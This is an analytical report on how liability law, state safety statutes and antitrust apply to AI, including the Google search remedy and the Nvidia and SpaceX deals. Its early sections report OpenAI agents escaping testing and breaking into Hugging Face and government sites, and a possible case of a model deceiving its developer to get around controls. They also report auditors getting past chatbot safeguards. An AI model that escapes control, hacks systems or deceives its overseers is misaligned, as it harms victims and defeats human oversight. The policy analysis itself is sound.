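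The FTC has used its consumer-protection powers before against companies that failed to protect customers' data. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks. He told Reuters that logs showed the systems had been following instructions. This view makes liability simpler, since a company can't blame its model, but it conflicts with OpenAI's statement that no human directed the dangerous actions. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order to stop and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

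### State cases and the Australian inquiry

State attorneys general had already jointly demanded information from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026) describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI says its model most responsible for the attack was for internal use only. The difference matters because product liability and much of consumer law concern what companies sell.

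California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got around this difficulty by using two older laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a community, so the state can challenge the testing itself. He is seeking court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

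The penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted every person who had read a misleading safety claim, one million readers would mean $2.5 billion. Court orders may matter more than the money, because they could make OpenAI's voluntary safeguards mandatory. But public nuisance cases can be slow. In one, California local governments sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

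Arizona is criminally investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that apparently got into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters. The investigation may end without charges.

In a separate case, Australia has opened an inquiry into a breach of a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance system. Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. An inquiry like Australia's can establish what happened and whether officials protected the site properly, but making a foreign AI developer pay is harder when its staff, records and assets are mostly abroad.

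By mid-November, the official responses to the Hugging Face attack had produced much information and several legal threats, but no judgment or fine. That isn't necessarily a failure, since only four months had passed and the known damage was limited. A far larger accident would strain the law much more.

### Why liability weakens as harm grows

The judgment-proof problem that Shavell described could be very large in AI. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution would cut that risk to 0.5 per cent. The precaution reduces expected harm by $5 billion a year, but it reduces the company's expected losses by only $0.5 billion, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, the company won't buy it.

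The table keeps the company and the risks the same and changes only the size of the harm.

| Harm from the accident | Precaution saves society, per year | Precaution saves the company, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $0.05bn | $0.05bn |
| $100bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| $1tn | $5bn | $0.5bn |
| $10tn | $50bn | $0.5bn |

The company has the right incentive to prevent harms of up to $100 billion. Beyond that, its incentive stays the same as the harm grows. The leading AI companies are now worth far more than $100 billion, but their market value mostly reflects profits that investors expect in future. In October, for example, Anthropic held less than a tenth of what investors thought it was worth. Market value would also collapse after a disaster, just when the victims needed the money.

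Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, describes another difficulty in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). The title refers to rare AI events that harm a whole society, for example by destabilising political institutions. Companies have little reason to guard against such widespread harm because they don't bear its cost. Even a company with unlimited money might escape liability, because no single victim could prove a loss worth suing over. Kolt wants governments to prepare for these events in advance, as they should for pandemics.

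The attack on Hugging Face was not a black swan of this kind. It had an identifiable victim, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's point that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Preparing for an event that nobody has described is much harder, and a government that tried might write rules against the wrong danger.

### Insurance and punitive damages

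Defenders of liability have two main ways to repair the incentive. The first is for a government to require the company to insure the $900 billion it can't pay itself. At a 1 per cent risk, a fair premium would be $9 billion a year, and the precaution would halve it. The company would save $4.5 billion in premiums and $0.5 billion in its own expected losses, for the full $5 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

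But no insurer could pay such a claim. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024. Insurers would also have to guess the risk of an accident that has never happened. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. A 1957 law requires reactor operators to carry insurance and now also to share the cost of a large accident, but it caps what the industry pays. The government also licenses reactors.

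The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under his proposal, when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger harm it risked. Suppose the company in the example also causes one small accident a year on average, and the precaution would halve the number of small accidents too. If each one cost the company an extra $9 billion, the precaution would save it $4.5 billion a year in punitive damages, bringing its total saving back to $5 billion. The company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had money.

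Weil's idea suits the Hugging Face attack well because OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". But somebody has to sue, and Hugging Face didn't. The court would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never occurred. And the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss would rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face's loss were the $100 million that Delangue asked for, the limit would be about $900 million, a tenth of what the example requires.

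Weil's remedy also assumes that small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. That is plausible for agents that escape from a test, because one safeguard might stop both minor and major break-ins. It is much less plausible for a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, because the model might do no visible harm until the weapon is used.

Defenders of liability can fairly reply that officials face the same uncertainty. A regulator in May 2026 probably would not have known that OpenAI's tests lacked the monitoring software, though OpenAI knew. This is Shavell's argument about knowledge, and it supports using liability and regulation together.

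### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Some state lawmakers had backed advance safety rules well before the attack. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, including any that did at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

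California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

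SB 53 was therefore in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it fits the attack poorly. Most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which for property damage means more than $1 billion. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents arguably fit this category, though a court might have to decide. Bonta's two claims use older laws, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

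New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. OpenAI went public within about 72 hours of its July alert, so a deadline starting from that alert would have changed little. A deadline starting in late May could have brought in officials more than a month before the attack, if the agents' early messages had counted as an incident. Illinois lawmakers addressed frontier AI in SB 315, and in 2026 California added laws on audits, which SB 1047 would have required but SB 53 left out.

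Ferguson co-chairs a federal working group that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans early hearings on AI risks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes an audit she requested from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office's investigators got around the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and each platform supplied usable information for planning an attack in under 12 hours of testing. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the four. Still, the audit found a weakness before anyone was hurt, which lawsuits rarely do.

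### What the size thresholds mean for small rivals

The $500 million revenue threshold addresses much of the worry about regulatory capture. Suppose the main duties cost $10 million a year. A start-up below the threshold pays nothing, a company that has just crossed it pays 2 per cent of its revenue, and one of OpenAI's size pays less than 0.1 per cent. The burden is still heavier for the company that has just crossed the threshold than for OpenAI, but probably not heavy enough to keep it out of the market.

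This protection leaves a gap in coverage. A new company can raise billions and train a powerful model before it has much revenue. SB 53 would still require it to report incidents, but not to publish a safety plan. If it also has few assets, the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter it, so the companies that liability deters least would also have the lightest duties before any harm occurs.

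A threshold based on training cost covers such a company at first, but becomes outdated as costs fall. At the rate Epoch AI found, a follower could match a $100 million model two years later for $12.5 million, far below the limit in SB 1047. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including openly available ones, to match its agents' hacking ability soon. A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger better than one based on revenue or training cost, but small developers would have to pay for testing to learn whether the law applied to them.

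## The Google search case: an antitrust remedy extended to AI

California's suit against OpenAI and the new state safety laws concern how companies develop AI, while market-based regulation tries to influence how many companies control it. The most advanced American example is *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about internet search whose remedy a judge extended to chatbots.

### From the complaint to the liability ruling

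The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a similar suit two months later. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard both cases together in the autumn of 2023. On 5 August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with the results. He summarised those findings a year later in his remedy decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

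Google's share of American searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89.2 per cent in 2020. That share alone puts the HHI at about 7,960. To show that Google had kept this position by improper means, the plaintiffs pointed to its contracts:

- Apple, Mozilla and other browser developers made Google the preset search engine in return for a share of its advertising revenue.
- Makers of Android phones had to install Google's search products to get its app store, the Play Store.
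- Phone makers and mobile networks earned a higher share of revenue if they set every default on a phone to Google. Nearly all the phones under these deals were on the highest tier.

Mehta held that the contracts were exclusive in practice and harmed competition. He rejected the states' separate claim that Google had favoured its own advertising platform over Microsoft's in a tool that advertisers use to manage their campaigns. He found that, under Supreme Court precedent, Google had no duty to deal with its rival. An AI company that simply refused to let a competitor use its model could rely on the same precedent.

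### How paid defaults kept rivals small

Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Its contracts with them covered the access points for about half of all American searches. Another fifth came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded. That left only about 30 per cent of searches open to rivals.

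A search engine improves with use. Google records what people type and which results they click, and uses these records to decide which web pages to visit, how often to revisit them and how to rank them. Any large search engine soon learns to answer common questions, but rare ones are much harder. If 1,000 people a year typed the same unusual question into their phones, Google would receive it about 949 times and Microsoft's Bing 13 times, based on the mobile shares Judge Mehta found.

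Better answers kept users with Google, more users brought in more advertising money, and the money paid for the next round of default contracts. Mehta found that this also discouraged others from investing. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive responsible for its deal with Google, said he couldn't disagree that Google's payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Neeva, a start-up that built a search engine with AI, couldn't compete without better distribution and left the market.

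The lack of competition hurt advertisers. The Justice Department's trial slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote Mehta's findings that Google had profitably raised prices "substantially above the competitive level" and given advertisers less information about their searches.

### What the remedy orders and refuses

Mehta heard evidence on remedies in April and May 2025 and ruled on 2 September. The plaintiffs wanted a judgment lasting up to ten years and Google wanted three, but Mehta set the term at six.

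| Proposal | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Google may not make them for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app |
| Ban payments for default placement | Google may keep paying, but only for a year at a time |
| Share data | Google must give qualified competitors some search-index and user-interaction data, but no advertising data |
| Syndicate results and ads | Google must supply both to qualified competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
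| Sell Chrome | No |
| Sell Android later if competition doesn't recover | No |
| Show users a menu of search engines | No |

The limits on contracts stop Google from using Search to push its AI products. It can't withhold the Play Store from phone makers that decline to install Gemini, its AI assistant, or forbid them to install ChatGPT alongside it. Under a deal that started in January 2025, Google was already paying Samsung to make Gemini the assistant that opens when a user holds down the side button. The deal lets Samsung offer other assistants, but Google is again paying for a default position, as it had done successfully in search.

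The data order covers only part of Google's search index, the database of web pages from which its search engine picks results. Qualified competitors get a list of the pages in the index and their addresses, with notes on duplicates, when Google first saw and last visited each page, how likely the page is to be spam, and which type of device it suits. They don't get the pages themselves or Google's scores for quality and popularity, so they still have to collect and rank the pages. Google must provide the list at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of producing one more copy.

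Each competitor gets the index data only once, because Mehta thought repeated copies would let rivals rely on Google's work instead of improving their own products. The web changes constantly, so the data becomes less useful every month. Its lasting value is probably that it shows newcomers obscure pages they would otherwise need years to find.

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown clearly enough that Google's illegal acts caused its dominance. His appeals court requires clearer evidence of this for a break-up than for rules on conduct, and Google's dominance also came partly from having built the best search engine. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, though the case concerned only the American market. The plaintiffs' own economist expected a sale to shift only 7 per cent of the market to rivals.

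She predicted that a ban on payments could shift 31 per cent, but Mehta considered the estimate too speculative. He worried more about the effect on Google's partners, such as Mozilla, which feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. If Apple kept Google as its default without payment because customers preferred it, Google would save billions of dollars a year. Mehta said he might reconsider the ban if his other measures failed to restore competition.

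### How chatbots affected the judge's reasoning

No witness at the 2023 trial described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did. Judge Mehta wrote that this second stage of the case was as much about stopping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about search itself.

Chatbots compete with search engines and also depend on them. A language model's training data contains nothing about later events, and its answers sometimes include false information. Developers reduce both problems by grounding the answers, which means the chatbot sends the user's question to a search engine and bases its reply on the results. OpenAI had asked Google for a partnership to do this, and Google declined. OpenAI was building its own search index and hoped to answer 80 per cent of queries with it. The remaining 20 per cent were harder to answer because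 they need obscure sources.

Google objected that chatbots were not part of the markets it had monopolised. Mehta relied on the Microsoft case, in which a judge in 2002 extended the remedy to technologies outside the original findings because they could threaten Microsoft's monopoly in a similar way to those in the findings. Chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, so Mehta applied the same reasoning to them.

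The rise of AI made the judge stricter about Gemini and more lenient about payments. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might challenge Google, and he thought these companies were better placed to do so than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He therefore found continued payments "more palatable" than he had in 2023.

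Mehta's description of AI as highly competitive needs some qualification. In the same opinion, he cites OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85 per cent of the American market for generative AI products in December 2024, against 7 per cent for Gemini and 3 per cent for Claude. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 7,283, not far below that of the search market. Better evidence for his description is how easily newcomers entered, with chatbots such as DeepSeek and Grok reaching tens of millions of users within months.

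### Which AI companies can claim the data

The plaintiffs had defined a qualified competitor as a company that planned to compete in the search or search-advertising markets. Because ChatGPT does much more than search, Mehta widened the definition to cover AI products and companies that compete "in or with" those markets. He wanted to leave no doubt that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply.

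An applicant must have a plan to invest and compete, meet data-security standards and accept regular audits. It must also pose no risk to national security, a requirement that would probably exclude DeepSeek. The plaintiffs decide who qualifies after consulting a Technical Committee, a group of experts that Mehta created to help enforce the judgment.

The definition sets no upper limit on size, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, could receive the same help as a small search company such as DuckDuckGo. This may weaken Google's hold on search while strengthening companies that already lead in AI. Google also owns part of Anthropic, one of the rivals the order is meant to help. Mehta rejected a proposal that Google report its investments in advance, finding it unrelated to the illegal contracts.

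### The appeals and the delay in sharing data

In December 2025 Mehta issued a further opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) on the terms of the judgment. The measures took effect on 3 February 2026. Storyboard18's *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling* (2026) reports that Google asked to suspend only the sharing of data and of syndicated results and ads during its appeal. Google accepted the other measures, including the one-year limit on deals to preinstall Gemini.

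By late May the committee had not set the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for choosing competitors, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Mehta refused Google's request for a pause that month because any data sharing was still months away. The plaintiffs hoped sharing would start in the autumn or winter, and must notify the court 45 days before it does so that Google can request a pause again (Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*).

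In mid-November the committee was still advising Mehta on how AI companies could use the remedy. It told him that they could receive Google's search results with safeguards that block grounding (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). If the final licences include such a block, a chatbot could presumably display Google's results but not use them to write its answers. AI companies would then lose the use that made the results valuable to them. Google has complained that the enforcers' proposals go beyond Mehta's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

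Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose the better product and were free to promote its rivals. It also says there is no evidence that they would have picked another search engine without the contracts. But the contracts helped make the rivals worse by denying them the searches they needed to improve. Even if it loses on that point, Google wants AI companies denied access to the data because their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covers.

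The enforcers want the appeals court to overturn the decision allowing payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The court will hear both appeals in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). A win for Google would cancel the data order, and if Google loses, it can ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor*, a Romanian article based on Reuters.

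### Was the remedy too weak?

In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google earns more from each search than its rivals do, so it can outbid them at every annual renewal. Mehta accepted much of this, acknowledging that the payments would preserve the forces that had made the market resist change, which could weaken his other measures.

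Investors also seem to have thought the ruling was mild. Google's shares rose more than 8 per cent the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *In major antitrust ruling, Google gets to keep Chrome and Android* (2025). But the rise may mostly reflect relief that Google could keep Chrome, and it doesn't show how much the data would help rivals.

The strongest defence of the remedy is that a payment ban might have hurt Google's partners more than Google. But Mehta mentioned a milder option than a ban, which was to let Google pay for distribution without making the payment depend on default placement. The plaintiffs hadn't proposed this, and he had too little evidence to judge it. A court would learn more from a test of that idea than from another argument over a complete ban.

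### Had new technology already eroded the monopoly?

Soon after the 2024 ruling, the American Action Forum's *DOJ's Google Search Case* argued that Mehta had not fully considered the competition from generative AI. The best evidence for this view is ChatGPT, which had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2024 even though Google held the defaults on most phones. Cue testified in 2025 that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. He named AI companies, not existing search engines, as possible replacements for Google on Apple's devices. On this view, Google's AI competitors need no help, and Google's appeal brief describes them as "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history".

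Other evidence from the hearing suggests that Google's position in search remained strong. Google's American searches rose by 1.5 to 2 per cent after it began putting AI summaries above its results in 2024. People rarely used chatbots to shop or to find a particular website, and shopping searches attract valuable advertising. No rival search engine had taken market share from Google.

A new technology can also strengthen an existing monopolist. Google could put its own AI in front of people who used its search engine and deny AI competitors the search results they needed. Cue thought AI companies already had excellent models and mainly lacked a large enough search index. It was therefore reasonable to hope that chatbots would end Google's dominance, but that hope was a poor reason to refuse rivals the data that might help them do so.

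### The time lag

| Event | Date | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 2 years 1 month |
| Liability trial begins | September 2023 | about 2 years 11 months |
| Liability ruling | August 2024 | about 3 years 9 months |
| Remedy ruling | September 2025 | about 4 years 10 months |
| Contract limits take effect | February 2026 | about 5 years 3 months |
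| Appeal hearing | January 2027 | about 6 years 3 months |

These figures don't include the years before anyone sued. Mehta found that the market had been frozen for more than a decade. Counting from 2009, the first year in his comparison of market shares, the remedy took about 16 years.

In 2024, the lead in AI changed hands four times in eight months. At that pace, it would have changed hands about 29 times between the complaint against Google and the remedy. While the lead keeps changing, such a delay does little damage, but the government also has no monopoly to sue over. A case becomes possible only once one company has pulled ahead and stayed there. If that company signed its first exclusionary contract in January 2027 and the government sued the same day, then at the speed of the Google case a judge would choose the remedy in November 2031. By then, as Narechania and Sitaraman warn,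 the damage to competition could be hard to reverse.

### Could the case be a model for AI?

The limits on Gemini are the most useful precedent. They took effect while people were still choosing their AI assistants, so in this one respect antitrust law acted before a monopoly had formed. But Mehta could impose them only because he had already found that Google had illegally monopolised search. No court has made a similar finding against OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither faces such limits on its contracts.

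The case also suggests that courts will rarely break up an AI company that grew by itself. Mehta noted that forced sales are best suited to monopolies built through mergers and acquisitions, which makes merger control more important for AI. Like Mehta, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google held illegal monopolies but did not break it up. In September 2026, a year after his ruling, she refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, the marketplace on which it auctions space on websites. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), she instead ordered changes in Google's conduct and six years of monitoring.

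Data sharing may be harder to apply to AI. Google's advantage in search came largely from records of what people typed and clicked, which a court can order a company to hand over. In AI, the scarce inputs are chips, computing power and skilled engineers. A court could order a cloud company to serve rivals on fair terms, but someone would have to monitor its prices and service every day, a kind of supervision that judges try hard to avoid. The separation and access rules that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would give that job to a regulator.

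Enforcers have some ways to move faster. American judges can stop a practice before trial if the plaintiffs show that they are likely to win. European competition authorities can issue interim orders while an investigation continues, as Italy's did over WhatsApp's ban on rival AI assistants. California's new law against monopolisation gives the state a separate basis for suits from 2027, although it doesn't shorten trials.

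## Partnerships, takeovers and cut-off access: Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and OpenAI

Judge Mehta thought forced sales best suited monopolies built through acquisitions, and AI companies are buying many other companies. Cloud providers have taken stakes in model developers, Nvidia has agreed to buy the main site where developers share models, and SpaceX has bought a coding tool that relied on other companies' models. These deals mostly join different layers of the AI stack, so they barely change the HHI of any single market. Competition authorities worry instead about vertical foreclosure, in which a company uses its control of one layer to shut out rivals in another.

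### Stakes in return for computing purchases

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships. A year later, FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In each partnership a cloud company invested in a model developer, and the developer promised to spend a large part of the money on that company's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending.

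| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the developer reportedly promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn, not counting any promise linked to Amazon's latest $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which agrees to buy $3 billion of computing from it. If supplying that computing costs $1.8 billion in chips, power and buildings, the cloud company spends $4 billion − $3 billion + $1.8 billion, or $2.8 billion, and owns a stake worth $4 billion. A pension fund would pay the full $4 billion for the same stake. These invented figures show how a cloud company can outbid other investors. The advantage shrinks when computing is scarce, because the cloud company could have sold that capacity to someone else. The cloud company also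 takes less risk than a pension fund. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

The cloud companies also gained rights over how their partners did business. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on alone.

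FTC staff saw several ways such terms could harm competition. A cloud company might keep scarce computing power from developers in which it owns no stake. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups needing short bursts of computing power, though the general chip shortage may explain that just as well. Exclusive contracts could make it expensive for a developer to switch cloud providers, and a cloud company could use a partner's confidential information to build a competing product. The staff did not claim that anyone had broken the law, and they had not gathered evidence from companies outside the partnerships.

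Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days after the study came out, voted to publish it but objected to the part about possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it, since the study was quick and covered only five companies. But he agreed with the staff about the danger, writing that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat.

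### Why Britain did not review Microsoft's stake

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated one of the partnerships as a possible merger. British law recognises three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, control of its policy in practice, and full legal control. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, the CMA can review a deal only when somebody acquires one of these levels of control or moves up to a higher one.

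OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped to secure his return and so might now control OpenAI in practice. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the regulator mainly feared that Microsoft would restrict access to OpenAI's models for its competitors in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong.

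In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA found that this had not increased to control. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In January 2025 Microsoft had exchanged most of its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, and had allowed OpenAI to pursue the Stargate data-centre project with other investors.

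Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that nobody should read the decision as giving the partnership "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Critics linked the decision to a change in the political climate around the CMA. But the case would have been legally difficult for any authority. Microsoft acquired its influence three years before ChatGPT existed, and British law normally gives the CMA only four months after a deal becomes public to open a full investigation. By the time the influence mattered, the CMA needed to find a further increase in control, and it did not find one.

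The investigation may still have had an effect. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the CMA and other authorities were looking at the partnership, and loosened its exclusive rights six months later. But OpenAI's enormous need for computing explains the second change at least as well.

The CMA's other inquiries ended at the same stage. It accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, and in 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic. The law firm Weil points out that the AI cases let the CMA consider whether a contract, and not only a shareholding, can give one company influence over another.

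### Licence-and-hire deals

A large company can also get most of what a start-up has without buying it, by licensing its technology and hiring its founders and engineers, while the start-up continues with fewer people. Google did this with Character.AI in 2024.

The largest example is the $20 billion deal that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 with Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* calls this a purchase and notes that Groq's chief executive and other key staff moved to Nvidia. Reuters describes it more precisely as a deal to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers.

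The legal form matters because American companies must notify the authorities before buying shares or assets above a certain value. Lawyers generally treat an exclusive licence as an asset but not a non-exclusive one, and Groq described its licence as non-exclusive. Hiring people isn't a purchase. So a deal worth about 150 times the current notification threshold may not require notice if it is structured this way.

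The HHI, the standard measure of concentration, also misses such a deal. Suppose a chip designer has 85 per cent of a market and a start-up has 2 per cent. A merger would raise the HHI by 2 × 85 × 2 = 340 points, far more than the 100 at which American agencies may presume harm in a market this concentrated. If the designer instead takes a licence and hires the staff, the start-up keeps its 2 per cent and the HHI doesn't change, even though the people who might have increased the start-up's share now work for the market leader.

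Enforcers can investigate anyway. In 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up Inflection's staff as a merger, and then cleared it. In the United States, the Justice Department has examined whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. That inquiry concerns Nvidia's conduct after its deal with Groq. If the department proved this, a court could forbid the practice, but it probably could not order the engineers to go back to Groq.

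### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Of the $12.93 billion price, about $11.9 billion goes to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion is for a share scheme to retain staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The site has more than 18 million users, who have shared at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

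Nvidia and Hugging Face are in different businesses, so the case against the deal is about foreclosure, meaning that Nvidia could use the site to shut out its competitors. Those competitors have to convince developers that popular models run well on their chips, and they use Hugging Face to test and tune models for their hardware and to reach customers. Once Nvidia owns the site, it could make models run fastest on its own chips or delay support for other chips. Competitors may also hesitate to share plans for new chips with a company that Nvidia owns.

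Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The main argument for the deal, given in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), is that Nvidia's backing could strengthen American open-source AI against Chinese competition. Hugging Face wants to grow to 100 million users.

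According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, which reprints Reuters, Justice Department officials have asked who Hugging Face's competitors are and whether owning it would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI models reach developers. The competitors matter because anyone can copy an open-weight model to another site, so Nvidia would gain little power if other sites are good enough. The questions overlap with a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Donald Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares and is close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but Reuters found no sign that Trump was involved.

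Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may face a harder test in Europe. In 2024 the European Commission examined Nvidia's $700 million purchase of the software company Run:ai at Italy's request, even though the deal fell below the Commission's usual revenue threshold, according to Profit's *Nvidia’s $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny* (2024). The Commission approved the deal that December. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027, so as of December 2026 American officials still had time to go to court before the companies combined.

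### SpaceX, Cursor and OpenAI's threat to withdraw

Cursor helps software developers write code with AI models from several companies. In April 2026 its owner, Anysphere, agreed to work with SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that SpaceX could buy the company for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee. In June SpaceX chose to buy Anysphere with SpaceX shares, and the deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026).

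The deal could lead to foreclosure by either side. SpaceX could favour its own Grok models inside Cursor and so take a sales channel away from Anthropic and OpenAI. Model developers could refuse to supply a tool owned by a competitor. Two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI announced that it would do so.

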